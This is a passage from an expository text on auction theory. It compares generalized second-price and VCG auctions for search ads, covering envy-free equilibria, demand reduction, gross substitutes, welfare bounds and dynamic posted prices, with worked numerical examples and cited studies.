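Advertisers can revise their bids at any time and learn roughly what their rivals will pay, so Edelman and colleagues look for bids that nobody wants to change once all values are known. There are many such equilibria, and some produce very little revenue. In the original example, bids of 10, 2 and 0 are an equilibrium. To get a position, advertiser 3 would have to pay at least 2 per click for clicks worth 2 to it. Advertiser 2 would have to pay 10 per click to reach the top position. Advertiser 1 is better off paying 2 per click for the top position than taking the second for nothing. Revenue is 400, half of what VCG would collect.

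But advertiser 3 can raise their bid to just under 2 at no cost, which makes advertiser 2 pay more. The worst advertiser 2 can do in return is to bid slightly less than advertiser 3, who would then get the second position at an acceptable price. Once advertiser 2 is paying 2 a click and gaining 200, the top position at 2 a click would bring a gain of 400. Advertiser 2 can safely push advertiser 1's price up to 3 a click, where the top position is no better for advertiser 2 than the second.

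Edelman and colleagues call an equilibrium locally envy-free if no advertiser would gain by exchanging bids with the advertiser one position above. Varian (2005) independently arrived at the same equilibria in *Position Auctions*. Ordinary equilibrium requires only that no advertiser wants to move up at the price they would actually face, which is the current *bid* of the advertiser they displace. Envy-freeness requires that no advertiser wants to move up even at the lower price that the displaced advertiser now *pays*.

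Let Pₛ be the total payment for position s. The advertiser in position s must not prefer position s + 1, and the advertiser in position s + 1 must not prefer position s. Together these conditions give

vₛ₊₁(xₛ − xₛ₊₁) ≤ Pₛ − Pₛ₊₁ ≤ vₛ(xₛ − xₛ₊₁).

So the extra payment for the higher position lies between what the extra clicks are worth to the advertiser below and what they are worth to the advertiser who gets them. The inequality also implies that advertisers with higher values get higher positions, so it is enough to compare neighbours. If advertiser 2 thinks the extra clicks from being in position 2 rather than position 3 are worth their price, so does advertiser 1, who values each click more.

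The payments follow by working up from the bottom, where having no position brings no clicks and costs nothing.

| Step | Extra clicks | Lowest extra payment | Highest extra payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no position to the second | 100 | 2 × 100 = 200 | 4 × 100 = 400 |
| From the second position to the top | 100 | 4 × 100 = 400 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

The lowest envy-free prices are 200 for the second position and 600 for the top one, for a revenue of 800. The highest are 400 and 1,400, for a revenue of 1,800. A seller could earn 2,000 by leaving the second position empty and selling the top one at advertiser 1's full value. The lowest envy-free revenue equals VCG revenue, because the envy-free payments here are the clearing prices of an assignment market, and VCG always charges the lowest clearing prices. GSP therefore earns at least as much as VCG in every locally envy-free equilibrium.

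### Which end of the range is more likely?

For revenue to reach 1,800, advertiser 2 must bid 7 and advertiser 3 must bid 4, each more than a click is worth to that advertiser. This is risky because advertiser 1 is indifferent between the two positions at those prices. If advertiser 1 cut their bid to 6, advertiser 2 would pay 6 for clicks worth 4. If nobody bids above their value, advertiser 3 must bid exactly 2 and advertiser 2 must bid between 3 and 4, so revenue is between 800 and 1,000.

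Edelman and colleagues argue for the bottom of the range. They imagine an auction in which a clock shows a rising price per click, and an advertiser's bid is the price at which they drop out. Advertiser 3 stays until 2. Advertiser 2 is then sure of the second position at 2 a click, a gain of 200, and stays in until the price reaches 3, where the top position would bring the same gain. This auction has only one equilibrium in which drop-out prices vary continuously with values. That equilibrium always gives the VCG payments, and advertisers can play it without knowing each other's values. Varian also finds the low end more natural, since an advertiser who bids this way is no worse off if they unexpectedly move up a position.

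Other researchers find the case for envy-free equilibria less convincing. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012) describes the arguments for choosing them as informal. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (2011) points out that an advertiser may have good reason not to push up a rival's price, such as keeping prices low in the long run through tacit collusion. Norman (2019), in *Evolutionary stability in the generalized second-price auction*, replaces envy-freeness with a test from evolutionary game theory. Under some conditions the equilibria that pass this test are locally envy-free, but Norman gives an example in which the VCG outcome fails it.

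Revenue under GSP depends heavily on which equilibrium the bidders play. *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions* (2014) computed equilibria for many simulated auctions and found that the seller earned about twice as much in the best GSP equilibrium as in the worst. Median revenue was similar under GSP and VCG.

### Should a search engine switch to VCG?

GSP is guaranteed to earn at least as much as VCG only in envy-free equilibria. The model behind this guarantee assumes that an ad's click rate is a factor for the ad times a factor for the position. *GSP with General Independent Click-Through-Rates* (2014) shows that without this assumption there may be no envy-free equilibrium, and the revenue guarantee fails. The model also leaves out automated bidders with spending targets, who don't maximise value minus payment.

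A seller who switches from GSP to VCG has to wait for bids to adjust. Suppose advertisers have settled on GSP bids of 10, 3 and 2, which earn 800. If the search engine switched to VCG and the bids stayed the same, advertiser 1 would pay 3 × 100 + 2 × 100 = 500 and advertiser 2 would pay 200. Revenue would be 700 until advertiser 2 realised it could now safely bid 4.

Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, report that by the summer of 2002 Eric Veach, the main architect of Google's GSP auction, had devised a truthful auction for clicks, which Varian recognised as VCG. Google dropped the idea because its engineers were busy with the fast-growing GSP auction, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids.

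In late 2012 Google adopted an auction close to VCG for contextual ads, which appear on other websites and match the text of the page. Google wanted to do things that GSP handled badly, such as enlarging the one highly relevant ad in a block of four and leaving out the three mediocre ones. Contextual ads also competed in second-price auctions on ad exchanges, where honest bids are best, so bids made for GSP put them at a disadvantage. Under the new auction, advertisers could bid honestly without guessing the page's layout.

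Varian and Harris describe a way to charge VCG payments without forecasting the clicks in each position. In the example, the search engine charges advertiser 1 a price of 4 for each click on their own ad and credits them 2, the difference between the next two bids, for each click on the second ad. After an hour, advertiser 1 owes 800 − 200 = 600, the VCG payment. One weakness of this method, which Varian mentions in a footnote to *Online Ad Auctions* (2009), is that advertisers profit from fraudulent clicks on the ads below theirs.

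### Do real auctions look envy-free?

Researchers can see bids and prices but not values, so they can't check directly where revenue falls between the bounds. Varian's 2005 paper tests a weaker condition that envy-free prices must satisfy. The cost of each extra click can't fall from one position to the next one up. In the example at the lowest prices, extra clicks cost 2 each for the second position and 4 each for the top one. If the cost ever fell, some advertiser would be passing up cheap clicks to buy expensive ones.

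Varian took 2,425 Google auctions from one day, each with at least five ads, and calculated how far the ads' quality scores would have to change for the prices to be envy-free. The average change was 5.8% and the median 4.8%. So the prices were close to envy-free, but the test doesn't show whether they were at the low or high end of the envy-free range. Prices of 3 and 2 a click are the lowest envy-free prices if the advertisers value clicks at 10, 4 and 2, but the highest if they value them at 4, 2 and 2.

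Varian's 2009 paper estimates how much clicks are worth to advertisers. He calculated the lower position and cost each advertiser would have had with half its bid, and treated the money saved per lost click as a minimum for the advertiser's value per click. Total value came to between 2 and 2.3 times total spending. Bids were only 25–30% above prices, so on average advertisers bid roughly 60% of what a click was worth to them. VCG revenue calculated from those bids would have been far too low, which supports Google's worry about switching to VCG.

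Athey and Nekipelov (2011), in *A Structural Model of Sponsored Search Advertising Auctions*, provide a harder test, using Microsoft data on two search phrases. A single bid applies to many searches, while quality scores and competing ads change from one search to the next. If bids are envy-free in every search, each search gives a range for an advertiser's value, and the ranges should overlap. They found no advertiser for whom all the ranges overlapped. Even within a two-hour window, the ranges overlapped for only 5% of ads.

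They modeled advertisers as choosing one bid for an uncertain mix of searches, then used one week of data to estimate the advertisers' values and predict the next week's revenue. The model's average squared error per search, relative to mean revenue, was 0.08 for the first search phrase and 0.12 for the second. Models that assumed envy-free bids in each search had errors of 0.19 to 0.20 for the first phrase and 0.16 to 0.20 for the second, using either end of the envy-free range.

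With uncertainty, GSP can earn less than VCG. Advertisers understate their values by different proportions, so GSP sometimes ranks them in the wrong order. Athey and Nekipelov simulated both auctions with the values they had estimated. VCG earned 3.4% more than GSP on the first search phrase and about 11% less on the second. Welfare was higher under VCG on both, by 2.3% and 0.6%. Two phrases are too few to say which auction would earn more overall, but they show that the VCG lower bound on GSP revenue can fail under realistic conditions.

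A seller can also raise the bounds with a reserve price. In the example, a minimum of 4 a click excludes advertiser 3, and the lowest envy-free payments become 400 for the second position and 800 for the top one. Revenue is then at least 1,200 instead of 800. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) reports a large field experiment with search ads in which reserve prices increased revenue substantially.

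### How Google prices search ads now

Google's help pages still describe a second-price rule. An advertiser pays the minimum needed to clear certain thresholds and beat the ad immediately below. If there is no ad below, the advertiser pays a reserve price. The ranking depends on the bid, the quality of the ad, the context of the search and the expected effect of extras such as phone numbers.

Internal Google slides, an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against the company, are more explicit: "We run a generalized second price auction". An ad's score is its bid times its predicted click rate, minus a cost for showing it. The winner of each position pays the bid that would give its ad the same score as the runner-up's. According to the slides, this works well most of the time but raises too little revenue when competition is weak. One remedy is "squashing", which moves every predicted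 click rate towards the highest one in the auction.

Suppose the winner bids 5 with a click rate of 10%, the runner-up bids 4 with a click rate of 5%, and showing an ad costs nothing. The scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the winner pays 0.2/0.1 = 2 a click. If Google squashes the click rates by moving the runner-up's halfway to the winner's, to 7.5%, the runner-up's score becomes 0.3 and the winner pays 3, although no bid has changed. When the runner-up has the higher click rate, squashing lowers the price instead.

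According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency*, the judge in the antitrust case found that Google had used such "pricing knobs" to raise prices by 5% to 15% at a time, and that advertisers noticed the higher costs but did not realise that Google had caused them. The judge ordered Google to disclose auction changes that could raise advertisers' costs.

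The envy-free bounds still apply when a search engine weights bids by quality scores. As Edelman and colleagues show, each advertiser's value is multiplied by their score. But a seller who can adjust the scores can also move the bounds. The advertisers' response limits this, since they can lower their bids, change which searches they target or leave the auction. Google's slides describe experiments that change prices for randomly chosen groups of searches over several weeks to predict that response.

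## What goes wrong when buyers want more than one item?

With unit demand, the same payments are both truthful and market-clearing. This stops being true when a buyer may want two items, even two copies of the same item.

Suppose a seller has two identical units. Buyer 1 values one unit at 10 and a second at 8 more. Buyer 2 wants only one unit and values it at 6. The best allocation gives both units to buyer 1, for a welfare of 18. VCG charges buyer 1 a total of 6, the value buyer 2 loses by not getting a unit. At market-clearing prices, buyer 1 pays at least 12, because each unit must cost at least 6 or buyer 2 would want it.

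Suppose an auction sells two identical units and charges the lowest clearing price. Buyer 1 values a first unit at 10 and a second at 8, while buyer 2 wants only one unit and values it at 6. If both bid truthfully, buyer 1 gets both units at 6 each and gains 18 − 12 = 6. If buyer 1 claims to want only one unit, each buyer gets one, and the price falls to 0 because nobody asks for a third. Buyer 1 now gains 10. Revenue falls from 12 to 0. Welfare falls from 18 to 16 because buyer 2 gets a unit that buyer 1 values more. Economists call this tactic demand reduction.

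Buyer 1 gains by lying whichever clearing prices the auction uses. An honest buyer 1 gains at most 6. If buyer 1 instead claims that one unit is worth 1 and a second is worth nothing, buyer 1 gets a unit for at most 1, because nobody pays more at clearing prices than they claim an item is worth. That is a gain of at least 9. So no truthful auction can always charge clearing prices to buyers like these.

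### Which buyers have clearing prices?

Clearing prices exist in the example, so the trouble has another cause. They exist because both buyers satisfy the gross substitutes condition, meaning that raising the price of some items never makes a buyer drop an item whose price did not change. More exactly, if S is a favourite bundle and some prices rise, then some favourite bundle at the new prices contains every item of S that still costs the same. Unit demand satisfies the condition, as do values that add up across items and values for identical units where each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

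Kelso and Crawford introduced the gross substitutes condition in 1982, in a model of firms hiring workers, and proved that it guarantees a Walrasian equilibrium. Their procedure is the Crawford–Knoer auction with buyers bidding for bundles instead of single items. When a buyer loses one item to a rival, the prices of the buyer's other items don't change. Under gross substitutes, those items still belong to some favourite bundle, so the buyer keeps them and bids for replacements. No item returns to the seller once someone has bid for it, so any unsold item has price zero. When bidding stops, each buyer has a favourite bundle up to an error of ε per item, and letting ε shrink to zero gives exact clearing prices.

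Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, proved a converse. For any buyer who violates the condition, adding some set of unit-demand buyers gives a market with no Walrasian equilibrium. For an example of a violation, suppose buyer 1 values item A at 30, B at 20, C at 20, and any two or all three at 40. At prices of 20, 12 and 12, buyer 1 wants B and C, for a gain of 16. If B's price rises to 20, buyer 1 does best with A alone, for a gain of 10, and so drops C even though its price hasn't changed.

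Two more buyers now enter the market. Buyer 2 wants one of B and C and values either at 17, and buyer 3 wants only A and values it at 20. The best allocation gives B and C to buyer 1 and A to buyer 3, for a welfare of 60. Any clearing prices must support that allocation. B and C must cost at least 17 each, or buyer 2 would want one, and A must cost at most 20, or buyer 3 would refuse it. But at those prices buyer 1 gains at most 6 from B and C and at least 10 from A, so buyer 1 would prefer A and no prices clear the market.

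*Ascending Auctions and Walrasian Equilibrium* (Ben-Zwi, Lavi and Newman, 2018) restates Bikhchandani and Mamer's general test, which is that clearing prices exist exactly when the seller couldn't raise welfare by handing out fractions of bundles. In the example, fractions raise welfare to 62. Buyer 1 gets a half share of the bundle B and C and a half share of A, worth 20 + 15. Buyer 2 gets half of B and half of C, worth 17, and buyer 3 gets the other half of A, worth 10.

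Among classes of buyers that include everyone with unit demand, gross substitutes is the largest that guarantees an equilibrium. Outside that restriction, Ben-Zwi and colleagues describe another class that always has one. Each buyer may value single items as they like, but all buyers value any bundle of two or more items at the same number M, and an item never adds more to a bundle than it is worth alone. Buyer 1 above belongs to this class, with M = 40, but buyers 2 and 3 do not.

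### Why VCG charges less

Gul and Stacchetti also proved that a buyer's VCG payment is never more than the price of their bundle in any Walrasian equilibrium. The proof for unit demand works here too, with bundles in place of single items. At the equilibrium prices q, each of the other buyers likes their own bundle at least as much as the one they would get without buyer i. Adding this up over them gives, for buyer i's bundle Sᵢ,

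q(Sᵢ) + (W − vᵢ(Sᵢ)) ≥ W₋ᵢ

Moving the bracket to the right-hand side leaves buyer i's VCG payment there. The proof doesn't use gross substitutes, only that an equilibrium exists.

Clearing prices can exceed VCG payments for two reasons. First, they can charge a buyer more than the other buyers lose. In the opening example, buyer 1 pays 6 for each unit, although buyer 2 wants only one and so can lose only 6 in total. Second, buyers can push up the price of what they themselves buy. In an example from Gul and Stacchetti, a seller has three identical units and two buyers, who each value one unit at 10, two at 18 and three at 20. The best allocation gives two units to one buyer and one to the other. The buyer with one unit would want another at any price below 8, and the buyer with two would return one at any price above 8, so the only clearing price is 8. The seller receives 24 at that price,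 but only 12 under VCG, which charges 2 for the single unit and 10 for the pair. The buyer with one unit pays only 2 under VCG because a third unit would add only 2 to the other buyer's value. The clearing price is 8 because the buyer with one unit also wants a second.

A seller can't avoid this by treating a buyer who wants two items as two buyers who want one each. *A flow-based ascending auction to compute buyer-optimal Walrasian prices* (Eickhoff, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lone buyer who values two items at 5 and 1. The lowest clearing prices are 0 for both. If the seller splits the buyer in two, both halves want the better item until it costs 4, so the buyer pays 4 because the halves bid against each other.

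The lowest clearing revenue was supposed to be a floor, and VCG now falls through it. A different efficient auction wouldn't help, because VCG is the only one that is truthful, never pays buyers and never leaves them worse off than with nothing. The shortfall isn't a sign of weak competition either. In the opening example, a seller who holds out for 12 gets nothing once buyer 1 reduces demand, whereas VCG reliably earns 6. (If the market contains enough copies of every buyer and every item, the gap closes.)

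### Ascending auctions and demand reduction in practice

The ascending auction of Demange, Gale and Sotomayor also extends to gross substitutes. Gul and Stacchetti (2000), in *The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities*, define excess demand for this case and prove that raising the prices of the items in excess demand leads to the lowest clearing prices.

| | A alone | B alone | A and B |
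|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Buyer 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Both buyers start by asking for both items. Prices rise together to 3 each, then B alone rises to 4, and then both rise until A costs 6 and B costs 7. Buyer 1 takes A and buyer 2 takes B. VCG would charge buyer 2 only 4, and buyer 2 can get that price by asking only for B throughout. A then stays at 0, and B stops at 4, where buyer 1 is just as happy with A alone. Gul and Stacchetti show that honest bidding is an equilibrium of the auction if the lowest clearing prices equal the VCG payments. They also show that no auction of this type, which adjusts item prices in response to demand, reveals enough to work out the VCG payments for all gross substitutes buyers.

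Governments face the same problem when they sell debt. In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the market-clearing price for each unit. Milton Friedman recommended this format in 1960, and in a 1992 report US authorities said they expected it to make bids reflect investors' true preferences. The US Treasury adopted it for all its marketable securities in 1998. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) argues that the Treasury relied partly on a theorem about single-item auctions that doesn't carry over to multi-unit auctions. The top five bidders typically buy nearly half of an issue, so they can move the price.

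Ausubel and colleagues explain that the resulting allocation is inefficient because a bid for a later unit may set the price the buyer pays for all the earlier ones, so buyers shade their bids more on later units. A large buyer can then lose a unit to a small one who values it less. If buyers don't know one another's values and each values every unit equally up to some capacity, then for almost all capacities every equilibrium is inefficient. Experiments confirm that people reduce demand. In auctions of sports cards with more than two bidders, the effect shrank as competition grew but did not disappear.

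### Buyers with capacities

Perhaps the seller could drop the requirement that prices clear the market and require only that no buyer envy another. *Truth and Envy with Capacitated Valuations* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) studies this for buyers whose values add up across items, up to a maximum number of items called the capacity. A buyer with capacity 2 values a bundle at the sum of its two best items. Unit demand is the case of capacity 1, and buyers with any capacity satisfy gross substitutes.

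If every buyer has the same capacity, VCG is pairwise envy-free. Writing Sᵢ for buyer i's VCG bundle, buyer 1 doesn't envy buyer 2 exactly when

W₋₂ ≥ W₋₁ + v₁(S₂) − v₂(S₂).

The proof starts from the best allocation without buyer 1, then removes buyer 2 and gives buyer 2's items to buyer 1, who has room for them. If buyer 2 holds S₂ in that allocation, welfare changes by v₁(S₂) − v₂(S₂). But buyer 2 may have reacted to buyer 1's absence by taking one of buyer 1's items, x, and giving up an item j. The change for that item is then v₁(x) − v₂(x) instead of v₁(j) − v₂(j). The new change can't be smaller, because otherwise swapping x and j between buyers 1 and 2 in the VCG allocation would have raised welfare. The same argument handles longer chains of swaps. It requires only that buyer 1 has room, so it also shows that nobody envies a buyer with equal or lower capacity.

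Equal capacities don't make clearing prices truthful, though. In round numbers, the example that Cohen and colleagues use has two buyers with capacity 2.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Buyer 2 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

The best allocation gives A and B to buyer 1 and C to buyer 2. Buyer 2 has room for another item, so market-clearing prices must be at least 9 for A and 10 for B, and buyer 1 gains at most 24 − 19 = 5. If buyer 1 instead claims to want only A and to value it at 1, buyer 2 gets B and C, and buyer 1 gets A for at most 1, a gain of at least 11. Under VCG, buyer 1 would pay 10 for A and B, and neither buyer would envy the other. In this equal-capacity case, a truthful auction can therefore meet the pairwise condition but not the market-clearing one.

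When buyers have unequal capacities, even the pairwise condition can fail. Suppose buyer 1 has capacity 1 and values A and B at 2 each, while buyer 2 has capacity 2 and values A at 1 and B at 2. VCG gives A to buyer 1 for 1 and B to buyer 2 for nothing, but buyer 1 would rather have B for nothing.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if capacities differ and there are more items than the smallest capacity, any auction that is efficient, truthful and pairwise envy-free must sometimes pay a buyer. Three cases are enough to show this for two items and capacities of 1 and 2.

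| Case | Buyer 1's values for A, B | Buyer 2's values for A, B | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | x + 3, x + 1 | 1, 1 | A to buyer 1, B to buyer 2 |
| II | x + 3, x + 1 | x + 1, x | A to buyer 1, B to buyer 2 |
| III | 0, 0 | x + 1, x | Both to buyer 2 |

Let c be what buyer 1 pays for A in case I. By truthfulness, c depends on buyer 2's values but not on x. Buyer 1 has the same values in cases I and II, and buyer 2 gets B in both, so buyer 2 pays the same amount q in both. Buyer 2 doesn't envy buyer 1 in case I, so q is at most c.

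Buyer 1 also faces the same rival in cases II and III. An efficient auction gives A to a buyer 1 who wants only A exactly when they value it above x + 1, so to be truthful it must charge x + 1 more for A than for nothing. Since the auction never pays buyers, A costs buyer 1 at least x + 1 in case II. Buyer 1 mustn't envy buyer 2 in that case, and values A only 2 more than B, so A can cost at most q + 2. Together these give x + 1 ≤ c + 2. But c is fixed and x can be as large as we like, so this is a contradiction.

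Cohen and colleagues construct a truthful, efficient and envy-free auction for two buyers by allowing payments to them. Feldman and Lai show in *Mechanisms and impossibilities for truthful, envy-free allocations* that with unequal capacities and at least three buyers and three items, no efficient auction is both truthful and pairwise envy-free, even with payments to buyers. Such an auction exists if there are only two items, or if every buyer values each item at either 0 or 1. In the 0-or-1 case, VCG works if it breaks ties in favour of buyers with higher capacity. But even in that case, and even with equal capacities, a truthful and efficient auction cannot always charge clearing prices.

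### How much welfare can manipulation destroy?

A seller might charge clearing prices anyway and accept that buyers will misreport their values. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues, 2013) studies a mechanism in which buyers report gross substitutes values and pay the Walrasian equilibrium prices for those reports. The paper measures the welfare loss by the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the highest possible welfare to the welfare in the worst equilibrium of the reporting game.

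Without a limit on bids, the ratio is unbounded even for one item in a second-price auction. If the item is worth 10 to one buyer and almost nothing to another, the second can bid 20 and the first 0, and neither gains by changing their bid. Babaioff and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no buyer makes a bid that could lead them to pay more than their winnings are worth. A buyer who never overstates the value of any bundle satisfies this assumption.

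Assuming that buyers don't exaggerate their values excludes some sensible bids. In one example, buyer 1 wins items A and C for 1 each when everyone bids honestly. By exaggerating the value of C, buyer 1 lowers the price of A to 0 and still pays 1 for C.

Under this assumption, every equilibrium has at least a quarter of the highest possible welfare, however many buyers and items there are. The proof is based on what each buyer could get by bidding half their true values. Let S be the equilibrium allocation, S* the allocation with the highest welfare, and S′ᵢ the bundle that buyer i would win with that bid.

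1. Buyer i would pay at most the bid, ½vᵢ(S′ᵢ), and so would gain at least ½vᵢ(S′ᵢ).
2. The mechanism maximises reported welfare, and it could have given buyer i the bundle S*ᵢ instead. Buyer i's gain is therefore at least ½vᵢ(S*ᵢ) − Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the reported value that the other buyers would lose if they had to do without S*ᵢ.
3. The losses Lᵢ add up to at most the total reported welfare. Under gross substitutes, taking a bundle away hurts least when everything else is still available. Taking the bundles away one after another, which in the end destroys all the reported welfare, therefore costs at least as much as the sum of the separate losses.
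4. Reported welfare is at most the true welfare of S, by the assumption on bids.
5. In equilibrium each buyer already gains at least what the half-value bid would bring, and gains at most vᵢ(Sᵢ).

Summing over the buyers shows that twice the welfare of S is at least half the best possible welfare, so S achieves at least a quarter of the best. If buyers risk paying up to 1 + γ times the value of what they win, the guarantee falls from 1/4 to 1/(4 + 2γ) of the best.

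The argument covers any auction that maximises reported welfare and charges no more than the bids. It also covers buyers who are unsure of one another's values, since the half-value bid depends only on a buyer's own values. When buyers know one another's values, the quarter guarantee extends beyond gross-substitutes buyers to all submodular buyers, for whom an item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, as long as the bids satisfy gross substitutes. The guarantee therefore holds even in markets that have no clearing prices for the true values.

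The worst example in Babaioff and colleagues' paper loses about half of the best welfare through poor coordination, and they don't show that a loss of three quarters can happen. Buyer 1 wants one item and values A at 19 and B at 10, and buyer 2 has the reverse values. If buyer 1 bids 10 on B alone and buyer 2 bids 10 on A alone, each gets their less preferred item free. Switching to the preferred item would cost 10 and add only 9 in value, so neither buyer switches, and welfare is 20 instead of 38. Since both buyers have unit demand, these bids are also an equilibrium of VCG, although honest bidding there would give the best allocation. VCG keeps at least half of the best welfare under the same assumption on bids. Their example of demand reduction loses a quarter, and the one that opened this section loses a ninth.

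When buyers know one another's values, there is always a fully efficient equilibrium, but a welfare guarantee doesn't protect revenue. In the opening example, buyer 1 can bid 6 for each unit and buyer 2 can bid nothing. Buyer 2 could win a unit only by paying 6, its full value to buyer 2, so neither buyer gains by changing their bids. Welfare is 18 and revenue is 0.

Other papers give tighter bounds for identical units whose value to a buyer falls with each extra unit. *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (2012) shows that equilibria keep at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best welfare if buyers avoid dominated bids, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The loss can be greater if buyers may make any bids that don't exceed their values. *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions* (2013) shows that the price of anarchy, the best welfare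 divided by the worst equilibrium's welfare, is at most about 3.15, and gives an example where it approaches 2 as the number of units grows. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) finds the exact figure for auctions in which each buyer names one price and a quantity. It is about 2.188, so the worst equilibrium keeps about 46% of the best welfare.

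## Can market-clearing prices simply be posted?

Buyers have a reason to lie in an auction that charges clearing prices because their reports affect the prices. Posting prices in advance removes that reason. In the example of demand reduction, buyer 1 values two identical units at 10 and 8, and buyer 2 wants one unit and values it at 6. If the seller posts a price of 7, buyer 1 buys both units whoever comes first, and neither buyer can gain by misrepresenting their demand. Welfare is 18, the highest possible, and revenue is 14, compared with 6 under VCG.

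But the seller has to know in advance that the right price is between 6 and 8. Asking the buyers for their values would give them a reason to lie again, and a price of 7 could be inefficient if their values were different. A market-clearing price also doesn't guarantee efficiency. A price of 6 clears the market, but buyer 2 is then indifferent to buying, and if buyer 2 comes first and buys a unit, welfare falls to 16.

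### When buyers are indifferent

Unlucky tie-breaking can lose much more welfare than that. *The Invisible Hand of Dynamic Market Pricing* (Cohen-Addad, Eden and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two unit-demand buyers. Buyer 1 values item A at 100 and item B at 1, and buyer 2 values each at 1. The best allocation gives A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2, for a welfare of 101. All the prices in this table clear the market.

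| Prices of A and B | What can happen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 99 and 0 | Buyer 1 comes first and takes B, and buyer 2 won't pay 99 for A | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | Buyer 2 comes first and takes A, which leaves B for buyer 1 | 2 |
| 100 and 1 | Neither buyer gains from buying, and both leave | 0 |
| 50 and 0 | Each buyer strictly prefers the right item | 101 |

The prices 50 and 0 work because they leave nobody indifferent. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that fixed prices like these exist for gross substitutes buyers whenever only one allocation maximizes welfare. The lowest clearing prices, which a seller would post to imitate VCG with unit demand, are a bad choice because they always create ties, as Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2015) show in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* If an item with a positive price had no more interested buyers than copies, the seller could lower its price slightly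 and the market would still clear, so the original price would not have been the lowest.

When several allocations maximize welfare, there may be no fixed prices that guarantee one of them. Suppose buyer 1 wants A or B, buyer 2 wants B or C, and buyer 3 wants C or A, and each values either item at 1. Every price must be below 1, or a buyer might not buy. Suppose A is the most expensive item and C the cheapest. If buyer 2 comes last, buyer 1 may take B and buyer 3 may take C, leaving nothing buyer 2 wants. Welfare is then 2 instead of 3, and by symmetry the same can happen with any other price ranking. So fixed prices cannot guarantee more than two thirds of the maximum welfare, even if the seller knows every buyer's values.

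### Changing prices after each sale

In this example, the seller can achieve the highest welfare by changing the prices once. If buyer 1 takes A, the seller makes B cheaper than C. Buyer 2 then takes B, and C is left for buyer 3. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that such dynamic prices achieve the highest welfare in every unit-demand market, whatever the order of arrival and however buyers break ties. The seller must know all the buyers' values but need not know who comes next. Before each arrival, the seller takes these steps.

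1. Find a best matching of the remaining buyers to the remaining items.
2. For each matched buyer and each other item, work out how much value the buyer would lose by switching. In any circle of switches, where each buyer takes the next one's item, these losses add up to zero or more, because otherwise the switches would improve the matching.
3. Ignore every switch that belongs to a circle with a total loss of exactly zero. Those switches lead to another best matching, so they do no harm.
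4. Set prices so that any other switch saves the buyer less money than it loses in value, and so that nobody matched to an item they value is priced out.

Whatever the next buyer takes is then part of some best matching, and the remaining buyers can still reach the highest total.

This method does not work in every market that has clearing prices. Cohen-Addad and colleagues give an example with four items in which buyer 1 values A or D alone at 3 and B and C together at 4. Buyer 2 wants A or B and values either at 2, buyer 3 wants A or C and values either at 2, and buyer 4 wants only D and values it at 1. The only optimal allocation gives A to buyer 1, B to buyer 2, C to buyer 3 and D to buyer 4. Its welfare is 8, and a price of 1 for every item clears the market.

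For the prices to work whichever buyer comes first, D must cost less than 1, or buyer 4 might leave. A must be cheaper than D, or buyer 1 might take D. B and C must each be cheaper than A, or buyers 2 and 3 might take A. B and C together must also cost over 1 more than A, or buyer 1 might take that pair. But if B and C are each cheaper than A, the pair costs less than twice A's price. It therefore exceeds A's price by less than A's price, which is below 1. No prices meet all these conditions, and no scheme can guarantee a welfare above 7.5.

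Buyer 1 in this example violates gross substitutes. In *On the Power and Limits of Dynamic Pricing in Combinatorial Markets*, Berger, Eden and Feldman (2020) show that for any buyer who violates this condition, adding some unit-demand buyers produces a market in which no dynamic prices are optimal. This closely parallels Gul and Stacchetti's theorem about clearing prices. Cohen-Addad and colleagues left open whether every gross substitutes market has optimal dynamic prices. Berger and colleagues found such prices for up to three buyers with capacities. *A Two-Step Approach to Optimal Dynamic Pricing in Multi-Demand Combinatorial Markets* (2022) extended this to four buyers, and to markets in which each buyer wants three items, but the general case with capacities remained open.

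Dynamic prices also bring back envy, since one buyer may pay more than another for the same item. *Envy-free dynamic pricing schemes* (2023) shows that if buyers compare themselves with everyone over the whole sale, the seller is essentially limited to fixed prices. If they compare themselves only with earlier buyers, or only with later ones, envy-free dynamic prices can still maximize welfare.

### How much excess demand can ties cause?

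Hsu and colleagues keep the prices fixed and ask how many buyers may want the same item at the lowest clearing prices, which can be nearly all of them. Suppose 100 buyers each value one popular item at 1 and also value a different item, which no one else wants, at 1. The lowest clearing prices are all zero, so everyone may ask for the popular item. If buyers choose at random, about half will, and no tie-breaking rule helps if buyers must choose it without knowing one another's values.

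This example depends on exact coincidences among the values. Hsu and colleagues assume instead that no two different groups of values have the same sum, which is almost certain if the values contain any continuous random variation. If buyers have unit demand, the number who want an item at the lowest market-clearing prices then exceeds its supply by at most one, however many copies there are.

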